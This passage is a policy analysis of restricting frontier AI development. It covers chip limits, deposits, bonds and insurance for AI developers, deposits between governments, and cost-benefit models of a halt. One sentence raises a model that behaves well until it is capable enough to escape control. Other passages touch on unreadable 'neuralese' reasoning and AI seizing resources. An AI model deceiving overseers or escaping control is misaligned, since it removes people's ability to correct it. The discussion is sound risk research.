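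Hardware growth also has a safety benefit, because it lets developers make models more capable by making them larger while the models still reason in readable steps. To get the same ability from fewer chips, developers might have to let smaller models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Forethought accepts that this is a serious drawback but thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align such models, and could do so with help from less capable, readable ones.

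Its main argument for starting with software is that governments could change their minds. If unreadable models turned out to be dangerous, governments could allow more chips, though new datacentres would take time to build. If they started with chips and then found that they couldn't detect or stop a breach fast enough, they would have to demolish datacentres and factories that much of the economy relied on.

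This understates how permanent software is, because a government that can demolish a datacentre still can't make people forget an algorithm. Every improvement that leaks would help covert projects as well as legal ones. Forethought proposes better security, favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale, and designing software to run badly on chips outside legal datacentres. These measures might slow a leak's effects, but nobody has shown that they would work against a government. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected that research is harder to govern than compute, because the US and China would have to agree on which research was acceptable.

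Governments could let compute grow for a while and stop before the overhang became too large for them to respond in time. Suppose the two governments could reliably detect and halt a breach in three days, and wanted that to be no more than a tenth of the shortest possible explosion. The explosion would then have to last at least 30 days. If an explosion would take a year at the starting level of compute, the fivefold rule implies that compute could grow about 36-fold, which would make an explosion roughly 12 times faster. At Plan A's pace, the world would reach that limit in a little over two years, early in 2032. The two governments could raise the limit later if drills showed that they could stop each other's chips in hours. If the drills went badly, they would have far less to demolish than if they had let compute keep growing.

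## Bonds, insurance and other money at stake

A developer, a datacentre owner or a government can deposit money or pledge property as collateral. It gets the collateral back if it follows the rules and loses some or all of it if it breaks them. The amount taken can be small enough to suit a minor violation, such as a missing log or a training run slightly over a cap. Destroying a country's datacentres would be far too severe for such violations, and it makes no sense as a penalty for one company.

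Researchers have proposed several ways to put money at stake in AI development, such as bonds and insurance. Most of these proposals are only outlines, and most would apply to companies. Mining and nuclear power have used similar arrangements for decades.

### How large a deposit has to be

Deposits have to meet the same condition as pledged datacentres. If an owner deposits B and could gain G from a breach, and p is the chance that a regulator catches the breach and keeps the deposit, the deposit deters the breach only if

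p × B > G, which means B > G / p.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, price 120,000 H100 chips at $3.6 billion. If buildings, networks and power equipment bring the cost of the site to $6 billion, the owner would need these deposits:

| Gain from the breach | Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit must exceed | Compared with the cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 50% | $600 million | A tenth |
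| $300 million | 5% | $6 billion | The same |
| $3 billion | 50% | $6 billion | The same |
| $3 billion | 5% | $60 billion | 10 times |
| $1 trillion | 90% | $1.1 trillion | 185 times |

A $600 million deposit is realistic for a company that can build such a site. Very few companies could raise $60 billion, and even for them the deposit would be expensive. If the money earned 4 percent in government bonds while the company's investors expected 10 percent, a $60 billion deposit would cost the company $3.6 billion a year. Better inspections are much cheaper, since raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent cuts the necessary deposit by 90 percent.

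Regulators might also be able to take away the gain, for example by deleting an illegally trained model. The cheat would then profit only if it escaped detection, so the condition becomes

B > (1 − p) × G / p.

With a 50 percent chance of detection, this halves the deposit. With a 5 percent chance it barely helps.

False accusations make deposits less effective. If f is the chance that an honest owner loses its deposit, the condition becomes (p − f) × B > G. With an annual f of 2 percent, an honest owner with $600 million on deposit would expect to lose $12 million a year. Rerunning samples of a datacentre's work will sometimes produce mismatches at honest sites, so a single mismatch should cost the owner little or nothing until inspectors have investigated.

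### What to pledge and who holds it

| Form | Who holds the asset | What proves a breach | Who receives the money | Proposed for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A regulator or neutral fund | An inspector's finding | The state or a victims' fund | Yes, in outline |
| Performance bond | A bank or insurer that has promised to pay | Unfinished work | The regulator, to finish the work | No, an analogy with mining |
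| Escrow | An independent agent | A record that a verifier has checked | The customer | Yes, for AI agents |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | A judgment or settlement over harm | The victims | Yes, in detail |
| Catastrophe bond | A company set up to hold investors' money | A defined event or a court ruling | The developer, to pay for the damage | Yes, in detail |
| Permit with a purchase price | The developer, until the regulator cancels it | An audit | The regulator, which already has the price | Permits yes, forfeiture no |
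| Lien on a datacentre | The owner, subject to a registered claim | A breach of the contract, usually shown in court | Whoever holds the claim | No, an analogy with mortgages |

Cash is a poor pledge by Williamson's test because it is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so an official whose agency keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find breaches. It would be safer for one body to judge breaches, another to hold the deposits, and a third to receive any that are forfeited.

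Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention a scheme in which a company would pay a deposit, or take a loan to develop its model, and the money would come back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety issues. They borrow the idea from bottle deposits, which in Michigan achieved a 95 percent return rate within a year. "No safety issues" is vague and harder to prove than the return of a bottle, and a developer that would lose money over an incident has a reason to hide it. A deposit would work better if the developer lost it for concealing an incident and got most of it back for reporting one promptly.

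The money also has to be out of the depositor's reach. American nuclear operators must set aside funds to dismantle their reactors, and many do so in trusts they don't control. The regulator's minimum for a large reactor is $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the design, and is adjusted for rising costs. These funds pay for a known future job and aren't a penalty. An AI equivalent could pay to guard or destroy a bankrupt developer's model weights, which creditors might otherwise sell.

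A performance bond secures a promise to do a job. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they dig. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. The regulator can release 60 percent once the company has refilled and reshaped the ground, but keeps some of the rest until new plants have survived for at least five years, or ten in dry areas. A datacentre owner could post a similar bond when it promises to remove the network between its racks or to hand over chips.

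Some states let coal companies guarantee the restoration of mined land themselves, without putting up any assets. Wyoming accepted $411 million in such guarantees from Alpha Natural Resources. When Alpha went bankrupt in 2015, the state settled for a priority claim to at most $61 million. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's own promise to pay would take the same risk.

Escrow appears in proposals for AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises its email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The company deposits a reserve in escrow, and software records what the assistant does. A customer who suspects a violation puts up a smaller bond and files a challenge. A verifier checks that the record is unaltered and applies the rule, and valid claims are paid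 from the reserve. Inspectors could use nearly the same procedure for a datacentre's logs, though a rival government would attack the recording system much harder than an email company would.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) uses the term "compute bonds" for chip time that an AI agent deposits and forfeits if it violates a contract or fails a robustness audit, but leaves the detailed design for later. These bonds would secure ordinary commercial promises, so they share little with Plan A's datacentres in Mongolia beyond the idea of pledging compute.

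*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them, and those with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Regulators would audit at random and impose escalating penalties. The proposal is based on the European Union's carbon market, which issued too many permits when it began in 2005, and their price crashed. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent, although cheaper renewable energy and other policies helped.

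Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work into runs too small to need a permit. A cap on the total also doesn't limit the size of any single run, which is a problem for anyone worried about superintelligence. One rich company could buy most of the permits and use them all on one run, so the scheme would need a separate cap on each run.

A permit can also serve as a pledge if the regulator can cancel it without a refund. But the threat of cancellation weakens as the permit nears expiry. If a developer pays $500 million for five years, cancellation costs it $400 million after one year and only $100 million after four. The regulator could fix this by charging more at the start and refunding part of the price at the end.

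With a lien, the owner keeps its datacentre and doesn't have to put up cash. If the owner breaks the rules, whoever holds the lien can have the site sold and take what they are owed from the proceeds. But datacentre companies already borrow heavily against their equipment. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as security. If a $6 billion site already secured $4.5 billion in loans, a regulator with a second claim could collect at most $1.5 billion. It would probably get less, because chips lose value quickly and a buyer would pay little for a datacentre that had just lost its licence. A lien is more useful if it also lets the regulator take control of the site immediately, since a sale through the courts could take months.

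### Insurance against AI disasters

Insurance differs from a deposit because the insurer, not the developer, loses the money after an accident. Insurance deters the developer only if the insurer charges more for dangerous conduct or refuses to cover it. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't let developers insure themselves against losing a deposit.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement of a developer's safety. An auditor paid by the developer has much less to lose from a lenient report. This is a good reason to involve insurers, but they also compete for customers and sometimes charge too little to win them.

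Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, tries to design a requirement that avoids this. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a financially strong insurer, and couldn't use a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout would like the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want them to be careful.

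Insurers are unlikely to offer this cover voluntarily. They told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore wants governments to threaten to make insurers share the risk if the developers don't set up a mutual insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in such a requirement, but the company didn't fund the research.

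Nuclear power is the usual precedent. American reactor operators have had special liability cover since 1957. PolicyRisk's *Price-Anderson Act* puts the total cover at about $13.5 billion, including about $450 million of private insurance for each reactor. If an accident costs more than the private insurance, all the operators contribute. The private insurance has since risen to $500 million for each reactor, and the total to about $16 billion. Even that would not cover the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, including dismantling the plant.

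CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, to be introduced in stages. It would start with a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers can't price a risk without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help insurers price common failures much sooner than catastrophes, for which there might be no data until it was too late.

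Investors could also carry some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate company, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Otherwise, they eventually get their money back.

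The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. An independent safety index would raise or lower each developer's fee.

The event that triggers payment is hard to define. A court ruling is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some limit, is quick but might not be a real disaster. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after the measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms who is liable. With either trigger, the investors lose their money and the developer doesn't, so the bond gives the developer an incentive only through the fee it pays. A bad safety rating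 that doubled a $10 million fee wouldn't stop a developer from taking a shortcut worth $300 million.

### Losses larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows why large fines and damages may deter less than they appear to. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, and will be no more careful than if the harm were that small. If W is everything a company owns, the condition for deterring a breach is

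p × (the smaller of B and W) > G,

where B is now the fine. Raising the fine above W has no effect. For an AI developer with $10 billion and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer's own expected payment is only $10 million, so it has far too little financial reason to prevent the disaster.

Trout considered which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, smaller companies such as Mistral probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise more money from investors. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A $20 billion bill is now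 much less likely to ruin either company, but a $1 trillion bill still would.

A government could refuse to license AI companies whose assets fall below a set minimum, or it could require companies to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance is usually better if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, insurance can make customers less careful, and a minimum-asset rule may work better. An AI insurer would therefore need much of the same access as an inspector. But a minimum-asset rule would exclude even careful small companies and leave frontier AI to the richest ones.

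Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which, if a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would jointly owe the rest. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do. But careful developers would have to pay for damage caused by careless ones, and their combined assets are also limited. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that a single failure could cause more damage than any insurer can cover.

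If an AI system killed most people or took over governments, no financial arrangement could provide compensation, because nobody would be left to enforce a judgment or spend the money. Trout argues that precautions against smaller disasters should still make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two have the same causes. That is plausible when the cause is weak security, but less so when it is a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control, because there might be no smaller disasters to learn from.

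It is best to penalize breaches that occur before any harm and that inspectors can prove, such as an undeclared cluster, a disconnected network tap or a run above the cap. The expected penalty then only has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rule, which may be a tiny fraction of the possible harm. Early rules also give inspectors more chances to catch a violation. If a developer has to take four forbidden steps to cheat, and inspectors have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one 94 percent of the time. For a breach worth $3 billion to the developer, the necessary deposit is $3.2 billion, compared with $6 billion if inspectors had only one 50 percent chance. The chances might not be independent, though, since a developer that had bribed the inspectors could get past them all four times.

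The threat of losing a deposit can deter shortcuts that save a company money or a few months. A developer that expected superintelligence to bring it trillions of dollars, or to put it beyond the reach of any regulator, would accept losing any deposit it could afford to make. To stop such a developer, regulators would have to halt the work physically, and criminal penalties might deter the people involved.

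### Deposits between governments

Governments can't rely on a court to collect fines from one another, but they can put down deposits in advance. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes that each country pay a deposit to a neutral body before an agreement begins. If any country refuses, the others get their money back and the agreement doesn't take effect. If all pay, each gets its deposit back once it has done its share. The model was designed for problems such as climate change, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

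Suppose the United States and China would each give up $100 billion by holding back AI, and that each one's restraint is worth $60 billion to both countries. If both comply, each gains $120 billion, pays $100 billion and ends up $20 billion better off. But a country that cheats while the other complies gains $60 billion and pays nothing, so cheating is worth an extra $40 billion. The condition in Gerber and Wichardt's *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), an earlier version, is

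deposit > (a − b) × c,

where c is the country's promised contribution, a its cost per unit and b the benefit per unit to that country. Here a × c is $100 billion and b × c is $60 billion, so each deposit must exceed $40 billion. The model assumes that the neutral body always knows who has contributed. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, each deposit would have to exceed $80 billion.

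An agreement can require each country to prove that it has complied. This would suit AI, because a government that refused to show inspectors its records would lose its deposit without anyone having to prove what it had trained. Requiring every country to pay before the agreement starts would be manageable with two countries, but with 190, any one of them could prevent it from starting.

It would be hard to find a holder that both sides trusted. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank, but the United States is its largest shareholder, and China would probably object. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Chinese officials would also worry about losing a deposit over Taiwan or some other dispute. China could afford $80 billion, since it has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves. The United States has far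 smaller reserves, apart from its gold, and it can issue dollars itself, so China might insist on a deposit in gold.

A country may also be unable to afford a large deposit on top of the cost of complying. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the task into steps and returning a smaller deposit after each one. This makes sense for pollution, where a year of cheating does roughly a year's worth of damage, but a year of cheating on AI might be enough to build a superintelligence. If the two countries replaced a single $40 billion deposit with ten yearly deposits of $4 billion, either could comply for nine years, collect nine refunds, then cheat in the tenth and lose only $4 billion.

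## Weighing economic costs against catastrophic risk

Restrictions on frontier AI cost money even when everyone obeys them. Companies write off investments, governments pay inspectors, and the public waits longer for whatever better AI would have brought. A restriction is worth these costs if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > D + I + E,

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the restriction, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss in a catastrophe. D is the cost of delayed benefits, I is the investment that goes to waste, and E is the cost of enforcement. Any danger that the restriction itself creates, such as a war over a suspected breach, belongs in p₁.

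Nobody knows most of these numbers, so a government can't use the formula to decide what to do. The formula is still useful for finding out which disagreements would change the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and a catastrophe would cost 50 years of output, or $6,000 trillion (about $730,000 for each person alive). If a five-year halt to new frontier models lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent, its expected benefit would be 0.03 × $6,000 trillion = $180 trillion.

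Suppose also that AI beyond today's models would eventually make the world 20 percent richer. If the halt moves that whole process back, the loss is

D = T × b × Y,

where T is the delay in years, b is the eventual gain (20 percent) and Y is yearly output. The loss is the same whether the gain arrives suddenly or over decades. Here it comes to one year's output, or $120 trillion. With $2 trillion of wasted investment and $100 billion a year for enforcement, the total cost is $122.5 trillion, and the halt pays.

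| Change to the example | Benefit ($ trillion) | Cost ($ trillion) | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 122.5 | 2 percentage points |
| The halt cuts the risk from 1% to 0.7% | 18 | 122.5 | 2 points |
| The halt lasts 20 years | 180 | 484 | 8 points |
| AI would double output | 180 | 602.5 | 10 points |
| Future people triple the loss | 540 | 122.5 | 0.7 points |
| The loss is only the world's present wealth | 15 | 122.5 | 25 points |

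Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should reject this halt even if it would eliminate that risk, because doing so would be worth only $60 trillion. People who think the risk is small can therefore oppose a long halt without being callous.

Enforcement and wasted investment make up 2 percent of the cost of the halt. Even if both were ten times higher, the benefits of the halt would still exceed its costs. The result depends far more on the value placed on human life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two ways to price human extinction. One uses the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and the other values each life at $50,000. American safety agencies use about $10 million a life, 200 times as much.

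For anyone who counts all the people who might ever live, the loss from a catastrophe is so large that the economic costs of a restriction hardly matter. On this view, a restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk at all, and harmful if it raises that risk.

### What the AI boom is worth now

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without datacentres and related technology. This figure leaves out any growth that would have replaced the lost investment. Furman thought that such growth might have made up about half the difference.

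Much datacentre spending also goes on imported hardware, which adds to other countries' output rather than America's. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that soaring share prices have made investors richer and more willing to spend.

Measured gains in productivity are small so far. One measure, which excludes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A halt would therefore mostly sacrifice future gains, and forecasts of those vary enormously. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites several mainstream studies that forecast AI will add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. At that rate, the 20 percent gain in the worked example would take about twelve years. In Anthropic's own extreme scenario,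 GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

Some of the costs people quote aren't losses to the world as a whole. A fall in AI companies' share prices mostly reflects profits that investors no longer expect. If those profits would have come from new services, the loss is already part of D, so adding the fall in share prices would count it twice. If they would have come from a company's power to overcharge, its customers gain what its shareholders lose. Fines, permit fees and compensation for chipmakers are transfers too. Construction workers and engineers who lose datacentre jobs bear a real cost, though a temporary one for most of them.

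Delaying one datacentre also mostly postpones its revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a one-year delay at a 100-megawatt American site at about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value over its lifetime. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, so the loss is less than a quarter of a year's revenue. Some customers can rent from a competitor during the delay, which they couldn't do if a government delayed every site at once. At the same rate, a one-year delay at sites totalling 10 gigawatts would cost $55 billion. A permanent closure could destroy nearly all of a site's roughly $10 billion value, but the MIRI agreement and Plan A would both let datacentres keep serving customers.

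A sudden halt could still cause a financial crash and a recession. If that reduced world output by 3 percent for two years, the loss would be $7.2 trillion. In the worked example, reducing risk by a further 0.12 percentage points would offset this loss. The strongest economic objection to a long halt is that it would delay growth and new medicine.

### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when faster growth is worth a chance of extinction. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his simplest model, AI makes people 10 percent richer each year, but each year of using it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

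g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, the gain of 10 beats the loss of 6 and people should use the AI. If δ is 2 percent, the loss is 12 and they should shut it down immediately.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra money loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, people with a γ of 1 would use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 percent richer and had accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

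Jones also considered a single gamble, taken at the moment people adopt the AI. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Many economists think γ is above 1. In that case, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because people value extra years of life much as they value not dying in a catastrophe. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

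Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 3 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from 27 to 91 percent, because many future people would also live longer.

These results are a warning against accepting large risks for the sake of GDP. They are less useful for judging the packages, because the choice in Jones's model is between using AI and never using it. The packages propose waiting until the risk is lower, which Jones acknowledges may be best.

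Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will build the AI anyway and asked what safety is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones supposed that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

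That is a lot to spend for a third of a percentage point, and the figure depends on guesses about how well the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different guesses. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He gave no weight to future generations in these figures. When he counted one future generation as large as the present one, the 15.8 percent rose to 29.5 percent. His 1 percent risk is also low compared with the 5 or 10 percent that he reports the median AI researcher gave in a large survey.

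Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar result with a different method. They found that even if the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, people should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of their consumption every year to avoid it. But this estimate assumes that giving up the consumption would make a good outcome certain, which no government can guarantee.

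Neither result directly supports a halt, because both models leave out the growth that a halt would delay. Both do support spending much more on inspections and safety research. A restriction that cost the United States 1 percent of GDP a year would be cheap by either standard.

### When delay costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most developed case against a long delay. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to wide attention, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

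Over five years, those deaths add up to 310 million. In the worked example, cutting the risk of extinction by three percentage points saves an expected 246 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a five-year halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths in its first years, the halt would lead to 31 million deaths but prevent far more. The second case is more likely, at least at first, because clinical trials and building hospitals and factories take time.

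Bostrom's simplest calculation compares the 40 years that an average person has left with the 1,400 that people might live if they never aged. A risk x of immediate death is worth taking if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends on the risk today and on how fast safety work reduces it:

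| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

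The longest waits come with fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. In the model, another year's delay is worthwhile roughly as long as

r × P > m × (1 − P),

where P is the current risk, r is the yearly fall in that risk, and m is the yearly chance of dying from something else.

Bostrom sets m, the annual death rate, at 2.5 percent, which gives people another 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and a constant 2.5 percent rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. If m is 1 percent, which allows for the population aging, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about eight years. So the table overstates the case for haste,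 at least for moderate risks.

The best waiting time also depends on other assumptions. In the same case, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety work goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before wide release. MIRI would stop development before any such system exists. Plan A would pause later than MIRI but earlier than Bostrom, when AI reaches expert level.

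Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He says that counting future generations could change the result and that his models aren't by themselves a policy recommendation. If unborn people count equally, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with the whole future, provided that it makes extinction less likely. Among living people, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, but they don't necessarily want one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

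### How much safety a pause could buy

Economists have recently begun to model what happens during a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a leading AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building better models and doing safety research. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan sets the chance of losing control during that time at 75 percent, following an example from the AI Futures Project.

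In Gan's main policy, the company first puts all its chips into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. After a year it has more chips, so it can follow that path at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. Each milestone can be at most 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake the company.

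This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value of the company's services for the first two years, but only 13 percent of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, a 7.5-month pause can meet the same limits, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

However, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the true figure is less than 57 percent of Gan's assumption, no policy can keep the monthly risk below about 1 percent without missing the deadline. The 75 percent figure is also a judgement. The model provides stronger evidence that a short pause could cost little than that it would work.

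Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), suggests that an agreement would let companies pause for longer. A company that pauses alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. If both pause, the paper estimates the chance of catastrophe at 6.7 percent for a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. But if the dangerous period of development lasts three years instead of 18 months, these figures rise to 26 and 10 percent.

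A government may refuse a pause that would benefit the world, because it counts only its own gains and losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a joint moratorium is in rival states' interest once each expects to lose more from uncontrolled AI than it could gain from supremacy. Few governments seem to expect this now, though the paper reports signs that this is changing.

### What the MIRI agreement and Plan A would cost

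Scher and colleagues accept that the MIRI agreement would make the world forgo new AI capabilities and would cause losses in financial markets. People would still benefit from today's models, but the halt could last for decades. In the worked example, a 20-year halt must cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to be worthwhile, or by 40 if AI would double output. MIRI's researchers, who think catastrophe is close to certain, would find the halt well worthwhile even if it had to cut the risk by 40 points, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would not, because the halt couldn't cut it by more than 10.

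Plan A is meant to cost the economy much less. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, superintelligence is delayed by ten years, but people get new models up to the level of the best experts, and chips and robots multiply. The AI Futures Project says it is recommending the deal but predicting its effects, so the scenario's fast growth is a forecast.

The plan's cost depends on how much of superintelligence's benefit expert-level AI can provide. Suppose superintelligence would double the world's output and expert-level AI supplies half of that gain without delay. Waiting ten years for the other half costs five years' output, the same as delaying the entire gain by five years. If expert-level AI supplies nine tenths of the gain, the cost falls to one year's output. Both costs would be somewhat higher in practice, because the deal would also delay expert-level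 AI.

The scenario's hundredfold growth in computing power between 2030 and 2033 looks hard to pay for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on datacentres at almost $1 trillion in 2026. If spending were still $1 trillion in 2030 and a dollar bought 40 percent more computing power each year, spending would have to reach about $36 trillion in 2033, equal to 30 percent of the world's current annual output.

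Only an economy that was already growing extraordinarily fast could afford this growth in chips, unless robots made factories and power stations very cheap to build. Plan A predicts that AI will bring about both, but the AI needs the chips first. AI and chip production might each speed up the other, as they do in the scenario. If the robots came a few years late, growth in chips would slow too. The world would then be poorer than Plan A predicts, but also safer, because there would be less spare computing power for a race if the deal collapsed.

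Investors would need a reason to buy all those chips. Plan A makes research public, so a company that found a better method couldn't keep it from competitors for long. Demand for expert-level AI might be large enough to make renting out chips profitable anyway. If it weren't, governments would have to subsidise the growth or accept less of it.

### Dangers that a restriction creates

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to secret projects or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI towards military uses. A pause that came too early could look pointless and lead people to refuse a later one when it was needed. A temporary ban could become permanent.

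The worst of these would raise p₁, sometimes enough to reverse the result. Suppose inspections on the scale of the MIRI agreement created a 2 percent chance of a lasting world tyranny, which people considered half as bad as extinction. If the worked example had omitted this risk, including it would reduce the net cut in risk from three percentage points to two. The halt would then be worth $120 trillion and would narrowly fail the cost-benefit test.

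An unrestricted race also risks tyranny. The AI Futures Project expects that if the companies managed to align their systems, one person or a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences. This risk should be compared with the risk of tyranny from the surveillance used to enforce a halt, and it isn't obvious which is larger. Surveillance probably gets more dangerous the longer a halt lasts, because better algorithms would force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller computers.

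Other dangers continue during a delay. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe that a safe superintelligence would remove, a 20-year halt adds about two percentage points of risk, compared with 0.2 for a two-year halt. A longer deal also has more time to collapse, and if countries had kept building chips for years, the race that followed could be faster than the one the deal prevented. These risks favour short restrictions with a clear purpose, except for people who think the danger from AI itself is very high.

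### Putting resilience first

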